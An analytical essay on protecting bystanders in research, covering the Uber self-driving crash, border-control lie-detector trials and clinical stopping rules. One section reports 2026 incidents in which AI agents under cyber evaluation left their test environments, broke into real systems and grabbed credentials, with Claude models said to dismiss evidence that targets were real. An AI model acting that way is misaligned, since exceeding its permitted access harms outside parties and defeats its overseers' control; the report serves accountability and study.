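American research rules protect "human subjects", roughly the living people whom researchers study or whose private data they use. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop held by the US government's research-protection office, gives examples of people this definition leaves out. Students who agree to have recycled water in their dormitory bathrooms know not to drink it, but a visiting friend may not. A volunteer whom researchers infect with gonorrhea to test treatments could infect a partner.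 One professor wrote to 200 restaurants with a false story of food poisoning to see how the managers would respond, and a cook or waiter could have lost their job as a result.

Technology that records its surroundings can put bystanders at risk too. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* points out that sensors worn by a participant can pick up the people nearby. One participant worried that location tracking could cause legal trouble for undocumented people who traveled with him.

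US rules set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on bystanders and do not require their consent, according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch has argued that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders. A virus that escapes from a study can make a bystander just as ill as a participant.

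Some writers reply that researchers and review boards need not address these risks because the regulations do not mention them. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* counters that researchers, like everyone else, have an ordinary duty to avoid causing harm. That duty is the better guide, since a gap in a regulation does not make an injury acceptable. A more serious, practical worry is that a review board can read a consent form but may have no idea who will visit a dormitory or how far a virus will travel.

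Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, has argued for bystander protections since the mid-2000s. The need for them became urgent when American health officials considered letting researchers infect volunteers with Zika to speed up work on a vaccine. Zika is usually mild in adults but can severely damage a fetus, and an infected person can pass it on through sex. A volunteer's partner and future child could therefore suffer more harm than the volunteer. The Hastings Center reports that an ethics panel concluded such a trial might be justifiable in principle if it adequately protected participants and bystanders. But the panel advised against running one at that time, because it was unclear whether the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

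Members of the panel, including Kimmelman, then proposed a general procedure in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). They argue that existing regulation and ethics oversight deal poorly with bystander risk. They want funding agencies to identify studies that pose a "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves" and send them to a special group of reviewers. The reviewers would come from a national list of ethicists, policy experts, clinicians, patient representatives and scientists (University of Washington, *Clinical trials' ethical liability*).

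A procedure run by public funders would miss most live AI trials, because companies pay for them. But a regulator that grants exemptions could apply the same trigger, and would be well placed to do so because the company already needs its approval.

### How much risk is acceptable

Two existing standards could limit the risk to bystanders. Outside emergencies, US rules generally allow research without consent only if it poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Bystanders haven't consented either, so it seems they should have the same protection. Accident law is more permissive. Drivers and builders endanger strangers every day, and the law requires only that the risk be reasonable. In a talk at the OHRP workshop, Fernandez Lynch proposed that bystanders be exposed only to "reasonable research risks".

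In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonableness as a formula. Someone is careless if he omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1-in-500 chance of killing a pedestrian during a trial, and the regulator values a life at $10 million. P × L is then $20,000. A company must take the precaution if it costs $10,000, but may omit it if it costs $30,000. A minimal-risk ceiling would not let the company make that trade. Since a 1-in-500 chance of killing someone is far above the risk of an ordinary day, the company would have to pay for the precaution or call off the trial.

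Supporters of the stricter standard can point out that bystanders have less protection than participants in other ways. A doctor can keep a pregnant woman out of a study but can't prevent her from being a bystander. Nobody monitors bystanders' health or tells them how to withdraw, and they may get nothing in return. Supporters of the looser standard reply that a minimal-risk ceiling would forbid some studies that are no more dangerous than lawful businesses, and that it would be odd to let a company expose a neighborhood to a risk for profit but forbid the same risk when the aim is to learn something useful.

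That reply shows that research shouldn't face a stricter rule merely because it is research, but not that an exempted trial should get the looser one. A lawful business keeps its usual safeguards, whereas an exemption removes one. A sensible rule for exempted trials would combine the standards by requiring the company to take every precaution worth its cost, then having the regulator check whether the remaining risk to any bystander is still above the ordinary level.

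The ordinary level of risk is hard to define. Binik, in *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, notes that it is unclear whose daily life should be the baseline. Commentators usually choose either healthy children or the children in the study, and Binik rejects both. The same problem arises with adults. Someone who walks home at night along a six-lane road already faces more danger than someone who drives home to a quiet suburb. If each person's own daily life is the baseline, a company would be allowed to expose the first person to more risk because she is already in more danger.

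### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on its second lap of a test route, with an operator behind the wheel and no passengers.

Arizona had chosen not to add special safeguards for self-driving tests. This did not legally exempt Uber from any traffic law, but it left pedestrians in Tempe with less protection than those in San Francisco. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support such tests, and companies needed neither a special permit nor an approved safety plan. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company would not apply for a permit, Uber sent the cars to Arizona, and Ducey publicly welcomed them. Less than three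 weeks before the crash, he issued an order that allowed tests without anyone in the car if the company certified that it met certain conditions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash for 20 months. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. This left the operator to prevent a crash, and she was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

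The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the human tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed two further factors: Herzberg, the pedestrian, had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department had not overseen the testing sufficiently.

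The pedestrian's own conduct matters less than it might seem. People often cross roads where they shouldn't, sometimes while drunk or confused, and a company that tests cars on public streets has to plan for that.

Uber's trial failed one of the two standards for bystander risk by omitting precautions, such as a second operator, that would have been a small burden compared with the loss of a life. It probably failed the other too, by exposing bystanders to more than the ordinary risk of traffic. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million. If they had been as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of any death would have been about 3 percent. A single fatal crash can't establish a rate, but it is a good reason to doubt that the cars were that safe.

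The comparison with ordinary traffic was generous to Uber anyway, because a car driving laps for testing adds to the total risk on the road, while a self-driving taxi can replace a trip that a person would have driven. People also accept the danger of traffic partly because they impose it on each other and nearly all of them benefit from roads, but Herzberg got nothing from the test that killed her.

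Defenders of road testing can reply that everyone will benefit if it leads to safer cars. In Senate testimony, the NTSB noted that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error, and that automation could significantly reduce the toll. Many of them were pedestrians. The chance to prevent such deaths is a strong reason to develop self-driving cars and, eventually, to try them on public roads. But it does not excuse leaving out the second operator, who would have cost Uber money without preventing it from learning anything. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Later pedestrians gained from the crash, but the company could have looked for the same flaws on a closed track.

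Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez neglected her only job, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But she did not decide to remove the second operator or disable the car's emergency braking, and her employer had given her a task at which people predictably fail. Her conviction gives other test drivers a reason to watch the road, but it does little to encourage companies to make that task easier.

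The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated driving systems on public roads, but NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes, but reporting a crash does not protect the person who was hit.

### AI systems that left their tests

In 2026 several AI companies endangered bystanders in tests that were not supposed to affect anyone. Before releasing a model, a company tests how well it can break into computers by having it attack imitation targets in a closed environment. These tests were not meant to be live trials, and no regulator had granted exemptions for them. But in some of them the models entered the real systems of outside organizations, which had not consented and did not know a test was under way.

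The largest incident took place in July. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use.

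Hugging Face's users learned of the attack before anyone told them who was responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company was still investigating whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. On July 28 it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

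Accounts differ on who noticed first. In its announcement, OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the activity and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact. The state of California maintains that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If California is right, a bystander with a weaker security team than Hugging Face's might have had no warning.

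Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, the first of them in April. An announcement by OpenAI had prompted Anthropic to check its records. It found the incidents on July 24 and contacted the organizations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another incident affected 15 outside systems.

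Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. By September it had notified everyone it considered affected. It acted quickly after discovering each incident, but the organization involved in January had gone without a warning for at least half a year. The organization didn't know it had a problem, so it couldn't repair its systems or warn its users, who were also bystanders and had to rely on it.

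The July account also turned out to be too favorable. In it, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models themselves. It withdrew that judgment in September, after concluding that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. People harmed by a test need to know that a company may revise its first explanation.

Government testers caused a similar incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A public body dedicated to safety can therefore expose bystanders to risk, just as a company can.

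The remedies were mostly technical. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and went to the police. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff special access to its models for defense. Anthropic worked with the organizations it had reached to repair the damage. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentioned compensating the victims for their time or losses.

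Outside scrutiny focused on the models. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but their inquiry did not cover the company's plans for remediation. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. Anthropic later agreed to an investigation by METR with wider access. These inquiries can explain why the models misbehaved, but someone would have to ask the affected organizations whether they recovered.

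There is good reason to test AI systems without safeguards, because a company that doesn't know what its model can do may release something far more dangerous and expose the public to greater risk. This argument supports testing in a properly closed environment, much as the case for infecting volunteers with a virus supports doing so in an isolation unit. Bystanders have no reason to accept a risk that comes only from faulty containment.

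### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or oversight. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the agents also reached foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The complaint argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

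California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them. This law works well for bystanders because a state can sue over a danger spread thinly across many people, none of whom has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

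The suit may do less for those who have already suffered losses. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would go to the government. Restitution under California's unfair competition law generally returns money that the defendant took in, and OpenAI never received what Hugging Face spent on repairs, so Hugging Face might have to bring its own claim to recover that money.

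OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. These steps count in its favor, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The comparison with other labs is a weaker defense, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Judge Learned Hand used that reasoning in 1932 when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for sailing without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugboats had radios at the time.

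Fifteen states have demanded more information from OpenAI about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Fair selection

Hugging Face had a security team, lawyers and a public voice. Many people exposed to live trials have none of these, which is partly why testers end up testing on them, even if nobody plans it. A welfare office or a border force doesn't need to recruit, because people are already waiting in line. Someone who needs a benefit, a visa or a job has a lot to lose by refusing. Where the existing service is bad or absent, almost any AI system looks like an improvement. And if the system makes mistakes, people with little money or no vote are less likely to hold the tester to account.

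The Belmont principle of justice asks testers to choose a group because their question concerns it, and not because it is easy to reach.

iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the EU, shows how hard the distinction can be. Its developers wanted to speed up checks on people entering the EU by land. A traveler would register online and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed her face. Software then looked for tiny movements that supposedly revealed lying, and produced a score to help a real guard decide whom to examine more closely. The project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

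The lie detector had a weak scientific basis. In an early test with 32 people, some of whom had been told to lie, it was right about three-quarters of the time. That accuracy would be far too low at a border, where most people tell the truth. If one traveler in a hundred were lying, about 97 of every 100 people the system flagged would be honest. When a journalist tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered truthfully, it classified four of her 16 answers as lies.

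The organizers said that participants were volunteers who gave informed consent, and that the score would not decide whether anyone could cross. If so, the trial was considerably better than its reputation. But consent is hard to judge at a border. A traveler who needs to get in may think that refusing a guard's request would look suspicious, whatever the consent form says. The project also aimed its technology mainly at citizens of non-EU countries, who can't vote for the governments that would use it.

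Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, including its ethical assessments. In 2021, the EU's General Court ruled only partly in his favor, because disclosing some of the material could harm the developers' commercial interests. The EU's highest court rejected his appeal in 2023.

The AI Act would improve such a trial only somewhat. It classes lie detectors used by border authorities as high-risk but does not ban them. A developer testing one under Article 60 would need the travelers' consent, since the exception described earlier covers only law enforcement. However, the article's special protection for vulnerable people mentions age and disability but not dependence on the authority running the test. The trial's entry in the EU database would also be hidden from the public, as it is for police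 trials.

Medicine has tried protecting vulnerable groups by keeping them out of trials, and it went badly. In 1977 the FDA advised drug companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it did not reverse the policy until 1993. As a result, doctors knew less about how drugs affected women. In 2013 the agency halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, who clear the drug more slowly than men and could still be impaired when they drove the next morning.

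*Recruiting Terminally Ill Patients into Non-Therapeutic Oncology Studies* argues that some fields of medicine could not advance if researchers never asked seriously ill patients to take part in studies that could not help them. Such patients are vulnerable, it argues, but many can still understand a risk and accept it for the sake of others, so refusing even to ask them treats them as less capable than they are.

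The argument also applies to many AI systems. If a company tests a system for diagnosing skin conditions only on people with pale skin, everyone else will get either a system that nobody has tested on people like them or no system at all. Excluding people like the ranch worker for their own protection would leave them with the worst care and no evidence about how to improve it.

This argument is weaker for iBorderCtrl, because most travelers don't want a lie detector even if it works. An honest traveler might get through a little faster, but border authorities would get most of the benefit. Supporters can rightly say that if governments are going to use such a tool, somebody should first find out whether it wrongly accuses people from some countries more often than others. That is a reason to include people from those countries in the study, but researchers can recruit them as paid volunteers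 and test the tool far from any border, with nothing at stake.

Regulators could also ask whether the organizers would run the same trial on people who can easily say no. If a lie detector is ready to be tested at a land crossing in Hungary, it is ready to be tested on business travelers at Brussels airport. If the organizers expect those travelers to refuse, they should give little weight to the consent of people who are afraid to refuse.

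## When a clinical trial must stop

A patient usually can't tell whether a trial is going badly, because she sees only her own case. Someone who can see everyone's results has to decide whether to continue. Medical researchers have argued for decades about how to make that decision, and their rules are the natural starting point for live AI trials.

Suppose halfway through a trial, 30 of 500 patients on an old drug have died, compared with 20 of 500 on a new one. The next patient would probably prefer the new drug. But if the drugs were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15 percent of the time. If the researchers stop now, doctors may ignore the result, or switch thousands of later patients to a drug that is no better. If they continue, some of the people they enroll may die because they were randomly assigned the worse drug.

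### Equipoise

Assigning patients at random is usually justified by equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) asked whose uncertainty matters. If the individual doctor must consider the evidence exactly balanced, hardly any trial could begin, because a hunch is enough to tip the balance. No trial could continue either. The first pair of patients contributes as much to the final statistics as the last, so a doctor who is uneasy about enrolling the last pair should have been uneasy from the start.

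Freedman's alternative is clinical equipoise, an honest disagreement among experts about which treatment to prefer. A doctor may then firmly prefer one treatment, and even want the new one for her own family, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues disagree. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement. Equipoise and the justification for random assignment end once the people who see the results believe those results would persuade any open-minded clinician not to choose the losing treatment.

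A patient might reply that she came for her own doctor's judgment, not the profession's. Freedman answers that good medicine rests on evidence that can persuade other doctors, so nobody is entitled to treatment based on a hunch. He also thought that a doctor with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, might have a duty to disclose it. Disclosure lets a patient who trusts her doctor more than the consensus decline to take part.

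### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The risk of a false positive stays at 5 percent only if they check the data once. If they check repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that it reaches about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level. Across five separate trials, the risk of at least one false positive would be 23 percent. The increase is smaller within one trial because each check includes the data from the earlier ones.

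According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem for factory inspection during the Second World War. His method let inspectors keep testing until the answer was clear, but a medical trial might never reach a clear answer. Later statisticians instead fixed the number of interim analyses and set a boundary for each, which is the result that would justify stopping the trial.

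The table gives the three best-known boundaries for a trial with five evenly spaced looks and an overall false-positive risk of about 5 percent. Each number is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance.

| Share of data collected | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
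| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop at the first look but harder to reach significance at the last. A final test statistic of 2.2 would be significant in a trial without interim looks but isn't under Pocock's rule. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* expresses the same thresholds as probabilities. At every look, Pocock's boundary requires a result that chance would produce less than 1.6 percent of the time. Haybittle–Peto lowers that to 0.1 percent for the first four looks and uses the ordinary 5 percent at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. This suits most trials, because early results rest on few patients and are the least reliable.

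The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries assume a fixed schedule, which real trials often miss. Haybittle–Peto does not need one, because its early threshold is so strict that an extra look adds very little to the risk of a false positive. For the other two, researchers can use a method called alpha spending, where alpha is the accepted risk of a false positive. They decide in advance how much of the 5 percent they may have used by the time they have collected any given share of the data. If a meeting takes place late, or they add one, they calculate the boundary from the amount allowed at that point, which keeps the total risk at 5 percent.

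### Harm, benefit and futility

Researchers usually stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they require to stop one for benefit. Claiming a benefit means asking doctors to change their practice, and a mistake could expose thousands of people to a useless treatment. When a new treatment looks harmful, doctors only have to keep using the old one. Stopping too soon can still deprive later patients of something useful, but researchers can test it again. Participants also agreed to random assignment on the understanding that neither option was known to be worse.

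A trial of chemotherapy before surgery for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen has such a rule. Under its protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the trial ends after the first 80 patients if the rate of serious complications is at least 20 percentage points higher with the new approach. With equal groups and rates of 20 and 40 percent, the difference would be about 1.95 standard errors, far below what any of the three boundaries would require for benefit at that stage.

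The lower bar for harm makes sense only when one option is new. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)* compared restarting and avoiding drugs that prevent blood clots in people who had survived a bleed in the brain. Doctors could reasonably choose either, so harm from one option counted as benefit from the other. The protocol suggests requiring a difference of at least three standard errors, in either direction, to stop the trial.

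A trial can also stop for futility, when the results so far make it unlikely that continuing would show a worthwhile benefit. Participants would then be accepting burdens and risks in a trial that probably won't give a useful answer, though stopping doesn't prove that the treatment is useless. Statisticians can plan for the risk of abandoning a treatment that works, using a method called beta spending.

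The choice of stopping rule can decide whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applies different rules to a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. After two-thirds of the expected events, patients in one group were getting worse or dying at a rate about 12 percent lower than in the other. The trial would have narrowly continued under the O'Brien–Fleming rule but stopped for futility under Pocock's. Neither answer is the correct one, so researchers should choose the rule before they see any results.

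### The newborn ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of a failing heart and lungs. A pump draws blood from the body, passes it through a membrane that adds oxygen, and returns it. In the early 1980s Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan used ECMO on newborns whose lungs were failing and who seemed certain to die. Of the 40 larger babies treated in three centers, 28 survived.

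These babies had no comparison group, so the team planned a randomized trial, but it was reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the team's compromise, a form of adaptive allocation, in which earlier results change the odds for later patients. The team assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn, which began with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. Each ball went back in after it was drawn. If a baby survived, the team added a ball for the treatment that baby had received, and if a baby died, it added one for the other treatment.

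The first baby was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to standard care and died, which raised the odds of drawing ECMO to three to one. Every baby after that was assigned to ECMO. The team stopped randomizing once it had added ten ECMO balls, as its stopping rule required, and then treated two more babies with ECMO. All 11 babies who received ECMO left the hospital alive.

Such a lopsided result was not very unlikely. Once the second baby had died, the chance that the next eight would all draw ECMO was about 27 percent, given that the ECMO babies kept surviving. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three of the 11 survivors died after leaving the hospital, two of them with serious conditions they had been born with and one after a brain hemorrhage during ECMO.

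Many doctors were not convinced, because one baby on standard care could not show how such babies usually fared. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) notes that this baby was also the sickest in the trial. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that researchers made little use of adaptive allocation for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy. That was an overreaction, since the trial's main weakness was its starting odds.

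James Ware, a statistician at Harvard, and doctors at two Boston hospitals then ran another trial. They assigned babies to the two treatments at about even odds until four babies in one group had died, then gave every baby the treatment that was doing better. In 1993, British researchers began a much larger trial, randomly assigning babies either to referral to one of five ECMO centers or to continued care where they were. Their report, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), covers 185 babies with a wider range of illnesses, from 55 hospitals.

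| Trial | Deaths with standard care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, randomized phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, second phase | No babies assigned | 1 of 20 |
| Britain, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The British figures include everyone assigned to ECMO, although only 84 percent received it. For every three or four babies assigned to ECMO, one more survived. The organizers ended recruitment early, in November 1995.

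### Whether the later trials were ethical

Two statisticians thought that the Boston doctors should not have assigned any baby to standard care. Ware had defended ending randomization after 19 babies by calculating that there was only about a 1 percent probability that ECMO was the worse treatment. In *Comment*, Royall (1989) applied the same calculation to the ten randomized babies in Michigan and also got about 1 percent. He argued that, by Ware's standard, the Michigan results were already strong enough that the Boston trial should not have started.

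Berry (1989), in *Ethics and ECMO*, attacked the appeal to equipoise itself. He wrote that doctors are never certain and seldom agree, so clinical equipoise still existed after the Boston trial and could justify another one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a few dissenters as enough to establish equipoise. It is less fair to Freedman, who asked whether an open-minded expert could still disagree after seeing the evidence.

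Ware's *Rejoinder* (1989) answers that his team really was unsure. ECMO was invasive, doctors feared that it would cause brain hemorrhages, and ten babies in Michigan were a poor basis for treating hundreds or thousands of others. A 1977 review cited in Worrall's *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (2008) supports his caution. In it, new surgical and anesthetic treatments proved better in only about half of randomized trials, although their inventors usually expected them to succeed.

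The Boston results also supported Ware in one respect, because comparing babies given ECMO with earlier patients would have greatly exaggerated its benefit. Before the trial, 11 of 13 similar babies at the two hospitals had died with standard care, but in the trial only 4 of 10 did. Royall and Berry were still right that ECMO was better, and knowing that might have been enough to save the four babies.

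The team's decision about consent is harder to defend. In both American trials, researchers asked parents for consent only after their baby had been assigned to ECMO. Parents of babies on standard care did not learn that a promising alternative existed or that their baby had missed it by chance. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families confusion and later guilt. Ware added that because his hospitals did not offer ECMO for this condition outside the trial, telling parents would have caused distress without benefit. But he also reported that one eligible baby who could not enter the trial received ECMO at another hospital and survived. Some parents might have tried to arrange the same if they had known.

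Others thought the Boston team had stopped too soon. If ECMO made no difference and four of the 19 babies were going to die anyway, there was a 5.4 percent chance that all four would be in the standard group. Worrall reports that Stuart Pocock, who devised the boundary named after him, did not consider this strong evidence. Berry found a different flaw in the rule. If four of six babies had died with standard care and three of four with ECMO, the team would have switched everyone to ECMO, the treatment with the higher death rate.

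The British trial was easier to justify than the Boston trial, although more babies died in it. Fewer than 40 babies took part in the randomized and follow-on phases in Boston. In Britain, about 24 fewer babies would have died if those on standard care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO. The British researchers were asking whether a national health service should transport very sick babies with many different illnesses to a few distant centers, and they also checked for disability. Critics could say that the American results had already answered the question, but the advantage turned out to be smaller than those results suggested, which doctors could not have known in advance. Because there were so few centers, many of the babies might not have received ECMO without the trial.

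Worrall concludes more generally that nobody can judge whether such a trial is ethical without first deciding what counts as good evidence. People who accept only randomized trials will nearly always find the first one ethical, because by their standard nobody knows anything beforehand. Lantos and Frader, in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Ethics of Clinical Research in Pediatrics*, consider that standard unrealistic. Berry would go further and drop fixed boundaries. He would update the probabilities throughout a trial and stop when the value of further information no longer outweighed the harm to participants. This addresses the real conflict more directly than a significance test does, but someone has to set those values, and a sponsor that could adjust them midway would have considerable freedom to get the answer it wanted.

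### How early stopping exaggerates benefit

Every trial's results fluctuate around the true effect, especially at the beginning. A trial that stops early for benefit does so when its results look unusually good, so part of the apparent benefit is likely to be luck. An earlier review by Victor Montori and colleagues, summarized in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, covered 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. Half of them had recorded no more than 66 outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks. The typical trial reported that the treatment had cut the risk by 47 percent, a larger reduction than all but a few treatments achieve.

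In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues published the best-known study of whether trials that stop early for benefit overstate that benefit, following the plan in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009). They compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. If the longer trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20 percent, a trial that stopped early would typically have reported a cut of about 43 percent. The gaps were largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, and the difference remained even in trials with a formal stopping rule.

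Defenders of early stopping, including the statisticians Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, replied that the comparison was unfair. Trials with lucky early results tend to stop, so the ones that continue include too many unlucky results and understate the benefit. Comparing the two groups makes the exaggeration look larger than it is, while combining all the trials largely cancels it out. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had also shown by simulation that the exaggeration is slight when a trial has a strict stopping boundary and collects at least half of its data before stopping.

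Both sides can be right because they are concerned with different trials. A large trial that stops late can give a fairly accurate estimate, while a small one that stops after a few dozen deaths probably can't. The exaggeration may not mislead a doctor who only wants to know whether a drug works, but it may mislead one who has to weigh the drug against serious side effects. A drug that is worth the danger if it cuts deaths by 43 percent may not be if it cuts them by 20 percent. Requiring a minimum number of outcomes before a trial may stop for benefit would prevent the worst exaggerations. It would also keep some participants on a treatment that looks worse for a while longer, and they should know this before they join.

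### Staggered exposure after TGN1412

Statistical boundaries don't help when the first dose injures everyone who gets it. TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. On March 13, 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave it to six healthy young men, the first people to receive it, starting the infusions about ten minutes apart. All six soon suffered a cytokine storm, a violent immune reaction that can make organs fail. *Living in LALA land?* reports that they survived, but some had permanent injuries.

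The researchers had relied on tests in monkeys, whose immune cells responded differently. *TGN1412* lists several missed warnings, including slight immune reactions in the monkeys and too few tests on human cells. The starting dose was a small fraction of the amount that had seemed safe in animals, but was still far too high.

If the researchers had treated one man first and waited, the wrong dose could have injured one man instead of six. An expert group led by Gordon Duff later recommended this approach for first trials in people. Staggered exposure prevents a single mistake from reaching everyone before anyone notices it, though it doesn't protect the first participant. The wait has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. Several hours would have been enough for TGN1412, but not for a drug that slowly damages the liver. Waiting makes a trial longer and more expensive, but these are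 small drawbacks when nobody knows what the first dose will do.

### Data monitoring committees

In many trials the doctors don't know which treatment each patient is getting, and they aren't supposed to know which group is doing better. If they did, they might steer their sickest patients toward one treatment or stop enrolling people. Instead, a data monitoring committee, which typically includes specialists in the disease and a statistician, confidentially reviews the outcomes and side effects for each group. American rules require such a committee for emergency research without consent.

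The committee's independence matters because almost everyone else involved has a reason to want a particular result. The sponsor may have invested heavily in the treatment, and the investigators may have spent years on it. *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, a trial protocol, makes its committee independent of the sponsor, investigators, regulators, ethics committees and the participants' medical care. The committee also decides whether the people running the trial may see the results for each group while the trial is still enrolling.

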